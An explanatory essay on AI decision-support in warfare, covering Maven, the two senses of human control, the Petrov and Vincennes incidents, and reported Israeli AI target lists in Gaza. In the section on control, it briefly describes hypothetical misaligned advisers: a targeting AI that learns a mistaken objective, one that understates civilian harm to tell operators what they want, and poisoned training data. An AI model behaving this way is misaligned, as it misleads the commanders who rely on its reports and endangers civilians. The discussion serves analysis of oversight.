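# Military AI that only advises: control, war and the human decision

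## What control means when a machine only advises

A military decision-support system is software that gives commanders and their staffs information or recommendations while people keep the formal power to decide. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify vehicles in satellite images, merge intelligence reports, rank possible targets and propose ways of attacking them. A person reads the output and decides whether to give an order, and the software does not fire anything itself.

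The best-known example is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of a team that the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI into military operations, and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps shaped it through repeated exercises. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) names Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender and some Chinese experiments as comparable cases. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put Maven's active users at 20,000 in 2025. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

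Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems have drawn less scrutiny, largely because a person still decides. Whether that is reassuring depends on what "control" means and on what that person can actually do at the moment of decision.

### One strike, from sensor to approval

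Suppose intelligence analysts are looking for targets in an area of operations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a case like this. The analysts receive, all at once, intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual movement nearby. The first use of AI is to merge these streams into one picture. In Maven, computer vision (programs that recognise objects in images) also highlights images for analysts to review.

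*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps soldiers practise with Maven: they find a possible target, identify it, locate it, filter out whatever they may not lawfully attack, prioritise the rest, get approval from the chain of command, and assign a unit to fire. In the memo's example, AI does much of the prioritising. It produces a ranked list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks an entry and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs the available aircraft or guns with suitable munitions.

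Then news comes that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already in place. The revised option uses a munition with a larger blast radius, and the software supplies a new estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. If the commander approves, the process becomes automated again, and Maven can pass the target's details and the fire order straight to an artillery unit, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe.

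So software works both before and after the approval. The three people at the centre of the process make a real and difficult choice, but nearly all the information they weigh comes through the system, including what the object is, how much it matters, which weapons could reach it and how many people live nearby.

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve each action before it happens. If the fire order instead goes out by itself unless the commander presses a stop button within thirty seconds, the human is *on the loop*. The sensors, the ranking and the estimates stay the same, but the commander's silence now counts as consent. The US air defence systems Patriot and Aegis have had a mode of this general kind since the 1980s, in which they engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch it on. *Autonomy*, the extent to which a system acts without a person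 approving each act, therefore comes in degrees. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, arranges military AI along this scale, from systems whose options people accept or reject to systems that people only monitor.

*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel at which Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher, distinguished decision-support from decision-making systems by their link to force. A decision-making system can connect its own data processing to a weapon, while a decision-support system needs a person to turn its output into action. The distinction is clear enough in principle. In practice, a system that already drafts the order and sends it on approval is perhaps one software setting and one change of doctrine away from being a decision-making system, although a gun crew still has to load and fire.

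### Two senses of control

People who argue about these systems use "control" in two senses and often slide from one to the other.

In the first sense, users control the AI if it does what they intend. Engineers usually mean this by the control problem. This kind of control can fail in several ways. Developers may reward a slightly mistaken objective in training, so that a targeting system learns to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm. A system may give its operators the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. An enemy may corrupt the training data. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list all of these and note that researchers have seen them in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than a documented failure in war. A *misaligned adviser* is an advising system whose advice serves a goal its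 users did not set, whether someone planted that goal or it arose by accident.

Finding such faults requires continued checking after a system enters service, and the record on this is patchy. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The survey is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because it covered few projects and some were at an early stage.

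The second sense of control is whether the people in command determine what happens in the conflict. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent account of this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that writers on "loss of control" rarely say what control is, and they define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, or, in short, to "set and get goals". The goals must be attainable, so nobody controls a fair lottery. They must also be goals that would not come about anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise, even though it happens reliably.

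On this account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The available means must be varied and plentiful enough to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. And the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. The AI's obedience to its users, which is all that the first sense covers, falls under the last requirement. An army can meet that requirement and still lose control because its staff cannot keep up, or because its sensors mislead everybody, including the AI. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which matters a good deal for advisory systems.

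Control is also relative, in their account, to who has it and at what level. A general who orders reviewers to approve targets faster may get exactly the campaign he wants while the reviewers lose any real say over single strikes. A commander may win every engagement while the government loses control of *escalation*, meaning an increase in the violence or scope of the conflict.

The definition works less well in war, where the enemy tries to stop you from achieving your goals. In this sense, a general who loses a battle has lost control, even with an excellent human staff. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the context determine what "reliably" means. Their account is therefore good at locating where control broke down but poor at showing that AI was responsible, because that requires a comparison with what people would have done without it.

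In older military usage, control has the much narrower meaning of the authority a commander exercises over part of the activities of subordinate organisations. By that definition, a commander who approves every strike has control, whatever the approval is based on.

A military can have control in either sense without the other. In spring 2026, US forces came close to intercepting a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The AI had failed its users, but officials looked again and stopped the operation. Conversely, a ranking program may work exactly as specified while a hurried staff approves strikes that widen a war their government wanted to contain.

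Both can also fail together without anyone losing formal authority. A ranking program might learn to favour easily confirmed targets, while reviewers receive fifty entries an hour and approve nearly all of them. Strikes then destroy parked trucks, while the air defences that the command most wanted to destroy stay lower on the list. The reviewers make real decisions and could refuse any entry, yet the pattern of the campaign comes from a training error that nobody chose and that no single strike would reveal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a related worry about "gradual disempowerment", the loss of human influence in steps so small that people may notice only after they have given up authority. According to the paper, the idea still lacks a formal definition for military systems, and ways of detecting such a drift are only proposed.

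### How advice can settle events

The imagined campaign above depends on a commander who accepts what the screen shows. That can happen in four ways, only some of which require bad software.

An advisory system can supply the facts people use to judge its advice. Nobody can refuse to strike a building because it is a school if the only description available is of a depot. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, connect this to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "what you see is all there is", the habit of building the best story from the information at hand and treating missing information as if it did not exist. This matters more with Maven, which has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything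 app*). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air-campaign planners copying target data between spreadsheets and slides, where mismatched versions can lead to civilian deaths or strikes on friendly troops. Sharing one set of data removes those errors, but it may also remove the second source that would have shown the first to be wrong. Enemy deception or the location of sensors can also skew the data, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* warns.

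Choosing which options a commander sees is a subtler kind of influence, since every fact on the screen may be true. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A list of three strike options leaves out any others, possibly including waiting. The first option also acts as an anchor, and later judgments tend to stay close to it. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, said on a panel summarised by Woodcock that people have much less chance to catch a machine's errors when it proposes actions than when it only describes the situation. His fellow panellist Jurriaan van Diggelen expected users to stay more critical when an interface sets out the advantages and drawbacks of several actions than when it presents only the most probable one. Developers are meanwhile pushing for speed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give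 US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built around software agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own.

Advice can also weaken human control by arriving faster than anyone can check it. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes of this shortage of time, the first of which is inherent in the situation. A ballistic missile typically lands less than half an hour after launch, and advocates of AI in nuclear early warning argue that quicker detection would give leaders longer to think. But even a very accurate system may produce a rare false alarm, and with nuclear weapons at stake somebody has to verify every alarm, often without being able to see how the system reached its answer. Leaders lose time if verification takes longer than the time the software saves. This argument does not establish that it does, and nobody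 outside the military can easily measure either time.

In other settings, people lack time because their superiors expect them to work at the machine's pace. Stated ambitions make this plausible. The 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000, and Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. If a cell of 20 shared that load equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Three years earlier, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross had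 raised a related legal question with Woodcock's panel, wondering whether the law of war sets a speed limit.

The remaining route is fear of a faster enemy. A commander may know that the advice is shaky and have the authority to set it aside, but still follow it because a rival who does not stop to check could strike first. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the AI and the rival is no faster, as long as the commander believes the rival is. Amoroso and colleagues think that fear of lagging behind already influences the doctrine of the leading military powers, and the Pentagon's January 2026 memo announced an "AI-first" force. Of the four routes, this one is the hardest to observe from outside. Doctrine and memos show what armies are preparing for, but they cannot show that a particular commander skipped a check because of a rival.

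### Is a person who can say no in control?

Many officers would reject the worry. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The argument behind this is good. If no strike happens without a commander's approval, the commander can prevent any strike, and it is odd to say that someone with that power has lost control to software. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, similarly argues that AI that drafts plans of action should remain a tool and that human judgment is indispensable.

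Commanders also received bad advice before AI. They have always relied on staff officers to decide what information to pass up and which plans to propose. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as errors that happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures, and they see AI as a way to do better. On this view, critics are comparing AI with an ideal human staff rather than a real one.

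Another version of the objection is that most control lies in decisions made before the operator's last click. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines *meaningful human control* as direct oversight of a system by an operator who can intervene. It proposes to speak of command instead, because a hierarchy of decisions comes before any use of a weapon, including the choice of mission, area, rules of engagement and system.

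Much of this is right, and people did use the veto in the case of the Chinese ship. But a veto stops only what its holder has some reason to doubt, and the routes described above work mainly by removing those reasons or the time to look for them. *Meaningful human control* here therefore means control by a person who has the time, information and authority to refuse, not just formal approval. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the human is there as a fail-safe, to catch errors the system cannot catch itself, and that a person who cannot do this provides only a "procedural façade of control". They also describe an incentive not to use the veto. An officer who overrides the machine and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. The same incentive exists with human advisers, but a commander can ask a staff officer where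 a fact came from, and many current AI systems cannot give a trustworthy answer to that question.

Bad advice is an old problem, but AI can make it spread faster and further. An anonymous source familiar with the US military's use of AI said in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." A fault in a system that serves every headquarters can mislead all of them in the same direction on the same day, whereas a weak staff officer misleads only one.

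The chain-of-command argument holds only if someone higher up sets limits that fit what the system can do. Commanders who mainly demand more targets per day take control away from their reviewers without controlling the results themselves. Experiments are needed to measure how readily people defer to a machine even against other evidence, a tendency known as *automation bias*. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public, notes that few such experiments have been done in military settings.

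### Four questions for a real case

Much of what has happened in recent wars fits both Cooper's position and his critics', so general argument is of limited use. Four questions help with particular cases: what did the AI do, who could refuse, what did that person know and how long did they have, and what would probably have happened without AI?

Public accounts often leave out what the AI did. "The army used AI to strike a target" might mean that a program sorted photographs weeks earlier, or that it wrote the coordinates into the order, and only in the second case could a program's error send a shell to the wrong place. Who could refuse depends on which named roles had the power to stop the action. In the strike described earlier, the commander had that power and, less directly, so did the lawyer. It also matters whether anyone in those roles ever refused. A reviewer who rejects nothing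 in a thousand cases may have excellent software or no real choice, and you can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

Knowledge and time should be considered together because each is of little use without the other. A commander with ten hours but only a single unsourced assessment is hardly better placed than one with a full file and ten seconds to read it. Klonowska made the related point to the panel in The Hague that a person with one hour to use a decision-support system interacts with it quite differently from a person with five, so control is not something a system simply has or lacks.

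The comparison with a world without AI is the hardest to make and the easiest to skip. Commanders without AI have bombed hospitals and embassies, so a wrongful strike that involved AI is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. The comparison can also count against AI. When 20 people use AI to do work that once took 2,000, they approve some strikes that 20 people without it would never have considered. If the recommendation for one of those strikes was flawed, the alternative was probably no strike at all.

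## Two crises before machine learning: Petrov in 1983 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

In two crises in the 1980s, computers turned sensor signals into warnings or tracks on a screen, and officers decided what to do about them. The software followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. In September 1983 a Soviet officer correctly judged that his computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter, although the ship's computers held the correct data, and their captain shot it down.

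### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow that received data from satellites watching American missile fields. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he was also deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning system's code.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren went off and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Four more launches appeared within minutes, and the message changed to "missile strike".

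His job was to register launches and report them to the military and political leadership. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but every second he took left the leaders less time. The protocol required him to base his judgment on the computer readout. Other specialists watching the American missile force told him they had seen nothing, but officially they were only a support service.

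Petrov had three reasons to doubt the alert. First, his training had led him to expect hundreds of missiles. In an interview that the National Security Archive reproduces, he later said, "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles". Second, a detected launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real signal could have passed them all in those conditions. Third, the ground radars, which he trusted more than the satellites, showed no missiles.

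The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because those radars could detect a missile only well after its launch and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either. Petrov's judgment therefore rested mostly on the number of missiles, which he later called his main reason, according to Physics Today. He was making an inference about American strategy, which no sensor could detect, and it would have misled him if the Americans had planned to open with a handful of missiles.

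Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he later told the Associated Press, "I was only 50/50" (Los Angeles Times, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50*, 2015). Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. The satellite system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

### How much depended on one officer

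Petrov is popularly known as the man who saved the world, which is also the title of a film about him. The BBC interview supports this view by describing Soviet retaliation as almost certain in the political climate of 1983. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board, and the leadership feared a surprise attack.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks this version is wrong. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he says in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). Petrov was several layers down the chain of command and could neither order a launch nor prevent one. The alert went to the higher command centres automatically, whatever he did. Podvig argues that if those centres had believed it, the leadership would first have issued a preliminary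 command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. He thinks they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before giving the order itself. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Soviet general, also played down Petrov's importance, telling the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars.

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, disagreed. In a remark quoted in *Stanislav Petrov*, he said that leaders who heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. Podvig and Dvorkin describe procedure, while Blair makes an untested prediction about what frightened people would do. The procedural account seems stronger, because it explains why a satellite alarm alone could not have led straight to a launch. Still, if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces might have moved one step closer to launch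 in a very tense month, and his doubt made that less likely.

As a test of human approval, the case is more modest than the legend, and more useful. Petrov caught a machine's error early and with little disruption, in an organisation that had further chances to catch it. He thought luck had played a part. He said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed any of his colleagues would have passed the alarm on as real. If he was right, how well the human check worked that night depended on who was on duty.

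### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that could track many aircraft at once but could not tell what type they were. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed afterwards that identification was still a matter for human judgment.

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 06:47 GMT, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airlines shared with the Iranian air force. It climbed normally towards 14,000 feet inside its assigned air corridor. Its transponder, a radio device that answers identification queries from ships and ground stations, sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, rather than in Mode II, which only military aircraft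 use.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Navy analysts recovered the ship's data tapes and could reconstruct the aircraft's flight second by second. Fogarty's team then compared the tapes with what the crew had said and remembered.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded (nautical miles, feet, knots) | What the crew said, did or later recalled |
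|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 miles, Mode III code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; some remember hearing of a possible fighter |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft and climbing, 232 knots | The identification supervisor looks at the airline timetable around this time |
| 06:49 | About 40 miles | The first radio warning gives the altitude as 4,000 ft |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots, still only code 6760 | The supervisor announces a Mode II military code and a possible F-14 fighter; the label goes on the large screen |
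| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire on an "F-14" at 20 miles unless it turns away; one officer calls out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 ft, still climbing | The captain holds fire at 20 miles; one operator remembers the altitude starting to fall |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, 371 knots | The captain's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
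| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 ft, 380 knots | The supervisor remembers 7,800 ft, descending, at 445 knots; the captain fires |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, about eight miles from the ship. All 290 people on board died.

The right-hand column mixes words spoken at the time with memories investigators collected days later, and some of the memories are demonstrably wrong. One supervisor remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet when the aircraft was six miles away. Fogarty found that this altitude was real but came from 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

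The ship's radio warnings are better evidence of what people knew at the time, and they show that the correct data reached the crew. The sailors who broadcast them gave altitudes of 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. In some of the later calls, they addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "F-14" while reading out the figures of a steadily climbing airliner.

### How the wrong identification reached the captain

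The Mode II code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console, but a second device, which displayed transponder replies, did not follow a selected aircraft automatically. For almost 90 seconds it remained set to receive replies from near the airport while the Airbus flew towards the ship. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day carried signals much further than normal, and the supervisor mistook a reply from the airport area for the airliner's. Aegis itself never linked a military code to Flight 655.

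The standing instructions, recent warnings and experience in the Gulf made this mistake easier to believe. Under local guidance, ships were to label "all" tracks originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", according to the endorsements to the U.S. Department of Defense report. The regional commander, General George Crist, ordered a correction afterwards. The crew had also been warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend and knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

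In the last minute or so, the petty officer who coordinated the air picture began to report that the aircraft was descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously bends new data to fit it. Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out the shrinking distance, which others heard as altitude, or confused the two numbers on his display.

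The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air defence could have confirmed or ruled out the reports he received by looking at the console in front of him, but he passed them on without checking. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the ship's large screens did not show altitude. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat. The admiral who agreed to the engagement was on another ship and had no live data link to check the reports from the Vincennes.

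Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that any single error had decided the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft was heading straight for the ship from a military airfield and was not answering warnings. The label "assumed enemy" came before any of the crew's mistakes, which partly supports Crowe's view. But his view also suited a military that was explaining 290 deaths, and according to Crist's review, the descent reports had "a direct bearing" on the decision.

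The government at first repeated the crew's mistaken account. On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted these claims with Fogarty's findings.

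### When a human check adds errors

Unlike Petrov, who corrected a machine's error, the crew of the Vincennes misread a machine that was largely right. A person had to approve the action in the Gulf too, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. He had sensibly held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was emitting no military radar signals. But the information on which he based his approval was wrong.

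The number of people involved is a poor measure of such a safeguard. The identification supervisor, the coordinator, the adviser, the captain and the admiral all had some chance to stop the strike, but each relied on reports from the one before, and nobody brought in a second source at the end of the chain. Petrov had a second source, though it was of little use yet, and he had an argument that did not depend on his computer.

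There was a second source in the Gulf. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its sailors recognised the aircraft as a regular airline flight and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not recall hearing this. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless because it would not pass close to his ship, had no radar switched on, fitted past patterns and would pose little threat to ships even if it was an F-14. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards him, but it shows that the available evidence could support the right answer.

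Petrov and the coordinator on the Vincennes both compared the data with their expectations of how an enemy behaves. Petrov's expectations happened to be good and made him doubt the alarm, whereas the coordinator's led him to take the data as confirmation. An organisation cannot expect Petrov's result simply by telling its officers to use their judgment.

The Vincennes case also does not show that the captain should have left the decision to the computer. Fogarty's "might not have engaged" refers to a captain reading accurate data, which a person would still have had to interpret. A fully automatic system following the standing instructions would have started by assuming that the airliner was an enemy. It would also have had nobody to call out "possible COMAIR", although Rogers acknowledged that call only by raising his hand.

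The official consequences give some evidence about incentives. Petrov received a reprimand, formally for errors in the logbook, while nobody on the Vincennes faced discipline. Crist did send the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure, but the Defense Secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### The part played by confrontation

Much of what went wrong in the Gulf had little to do with computers. The ship was in a gun battle, its commander had minutes at most, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark by mistake a year earlier. After that attack, commanders received revised rules stressing that they need not wait for the enemy to shoot first. The White House concluded that the accident was "ultimately the result of the conflict between Iran and Iraq", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. That statement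 drew attention away from the crew's errors, and Fogarty's account of how the fighting began rests mainly on American witnesses. Still, it is very unlikely that the same crew would have fired on the airliner on a quiet day.

The Soviet forces that shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 suspected it of spying, and they made their fatal mistake without anything like the Vincennes's Aegis system. Armed forces that expect an attack can make this kind of mistake with either simple or very good equipment.

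The two crises also differed in how dangerous it was to wait. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union planned to launch only after explosions on its own territory, so its leaders could wait to see whether an alarm was real. Rogers believed he might lose his ship if he waited a few more seconds. A government can reduce this danger in advance by choosing forces and rules that can survive a delay. Otherwise, even a careful officer may feel obliged to act on a guess, with or without a computer.

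### Limits of the two cases

Both incidents are famous because they were dramatic, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a human check removes an error and how often it adds one. Podvig says that false alarms were relatively common and that the Soviet system had procedures for verifying them, so most presumably ended without making anyone famous. Thousands of airliners crossed the Gulf in the weeks before the shootdown without any ship firing at them.

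Petrov's story also depends heavily on his own memory, and the retellings conflict. The BBC article says both that he decided not to report the launches and that he telephoned headquarters to report a malfunction. Most likely, the alert had already gone up automatically and he called to say he judged it false. The film shows him agonising over starting a nuclear war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and was thinking only about how reliable the computer was.

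The psychological explanation for the Vincennes error also deserves some caution, because the two medical specialists reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed and their theory cannot be tested on a single crew. A 1992 thesis described by The Black Vault looked instead at organisational factors, and Fogarty's own report contains plenty of evidence of such factors. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into a new advisory post, where the officer also had to handle radio reports, and had left an inexperienced man in the job that normally coordinated air defence. Better training might prevent a similar error if the cause was stress, but training alone would not remove the cause if it was the layout of jobs and screens.

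The older systems also did less than the ones armies use now. Petrov's computer raised an alarm with a reliability rating, and Aegis displayed position, speed, altitude and codes. Neither ranked targets or proposed a strike. On the Vincennes, the crew labeled the aircraft an F-14, and the computer's data contradicted that label. In a system such as Maven, software may also supply the label, so an officer who checks the screen could see a wrong label presented as data.

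## AI target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have said that software labelled both buildings and people in this way during the Gaza war. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that by mid-December, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, which had 2.3 million residents. The military said at the time that AI was helping it to select many of them.

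The Gospel lists buildings, Lavender rates people, and Where's Daddy? alerts officers when a listed person has come home. Human Rights Watch (2024) classifies all three systems as data-processing tools, not autonomous weapons.

### Buildings, people and phones

The Gospel processes surveillance data and produces lists of structures to attack. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, names four kinds: ordinary military targets, underground targets such as tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are large civilian buildings that the army reportedly attacks to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. Little is public about how the program works, but Israeli officers have said publicly that such tools let them generate in days as many targets as used to take a year.

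Lavender identifies people suspected of being militants. Its developers gave it information about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the program learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target.

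Human Rights Watch thinks the method was probably "positive unlabeled learning". A program of this type learns from confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and a much larger set of people whose status is unconfirmed. Because it has no confirmed civilians to learn from, it scores people largely by how much they resemble the known militants. A militant's brother who calls the same numbers and lives at the same address may resemble him closely.

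Officers of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had described a similar system before the war. In a 2021 book, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, wrote that features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often could raise a person's score. In wartime these are poor signs that someone belongs to a militant group. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and a great many civilians moved.

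In February 2023, the head of the unit's AI centre gave a lecture about a tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

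### From a name to a strike

The fullest account of how officers used the list comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist writing for +972 Magazine and its partner site Local Call. For *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets.

They said that the army had previously reserved attacks on people in their own homes for senior commanders. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander and find out where he lived and when he was home. This was possible for a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for such attacks, whatever his rank, although it did not know who most of the junior members were.

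About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's lists and found that about 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The officers described the rest of the process for a suspected junior militant roughly as follows.

| Step | What the software did | What people chose |
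|---|---|---|
| Listing | Scored nearly every resident | Whom to count as a Hamas operative, and the score that made someone a target |
| Review | Passed the name to an officer | To check only that the person was male, in about 20 seconds |
| Locating | Linked the man to a family home and sent an alert when he arrived | To attack him there, usually at night |
| Choosing a bomb | No reported role | To save precision bombs for more important targets |
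| Estimating harm | Calculated, often wrongly, how many civilians were in the house | To accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant |
| Striking | No reported role | To bomb, at times, without confirming that the man was still at home |

Unguided bombs could bring down a whole small house, and officers would not spend a more expensive weapon on a junior militant in a high-rise. The danger to a junior militant's neighbours therefore depended partly on the height of his building.

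Some of the figures have better support than others. Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6 per cent of Gaza's population. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was a peak and that the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. The figure of 20 seconds per check comes from one officer's description of his own routine, though others also said that the check was brief. One officer put the limit on civilian deaths at 15 and another put it at 20. B. said that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and then rose again. On several occasions, the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a battalion or brigade commander.

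All six officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify what they said. The Guardian also published their testimony, but its report is not independent confirmation because, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* points out, it relied on the same sources. The testimony is more credible because several officers described their own actions, and some defended the practice and so had less reason to invent its worst features. One argued that an officer's time was worth spending only on senior targets. B. trusted the machine more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

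Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it could not document when or where the army had used any of the systems. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month belonged to 1,340 families. That fits a policy of bombing homes, but the pattern would be the same if people had picked the homes without AI.

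### What a 10 per cent error rate means

If Lavender listed 37,000 people and 10 per cent of them were listed wrongly, it misidentified 3,700 people. This calculation applies the error rate of a sample to the whole list. The result is not an estimate of deaths, because there is no evidence that the army attacked everyone listed, and strikes on the homes of listed people also killed relatives and neighbours who were not on the list.

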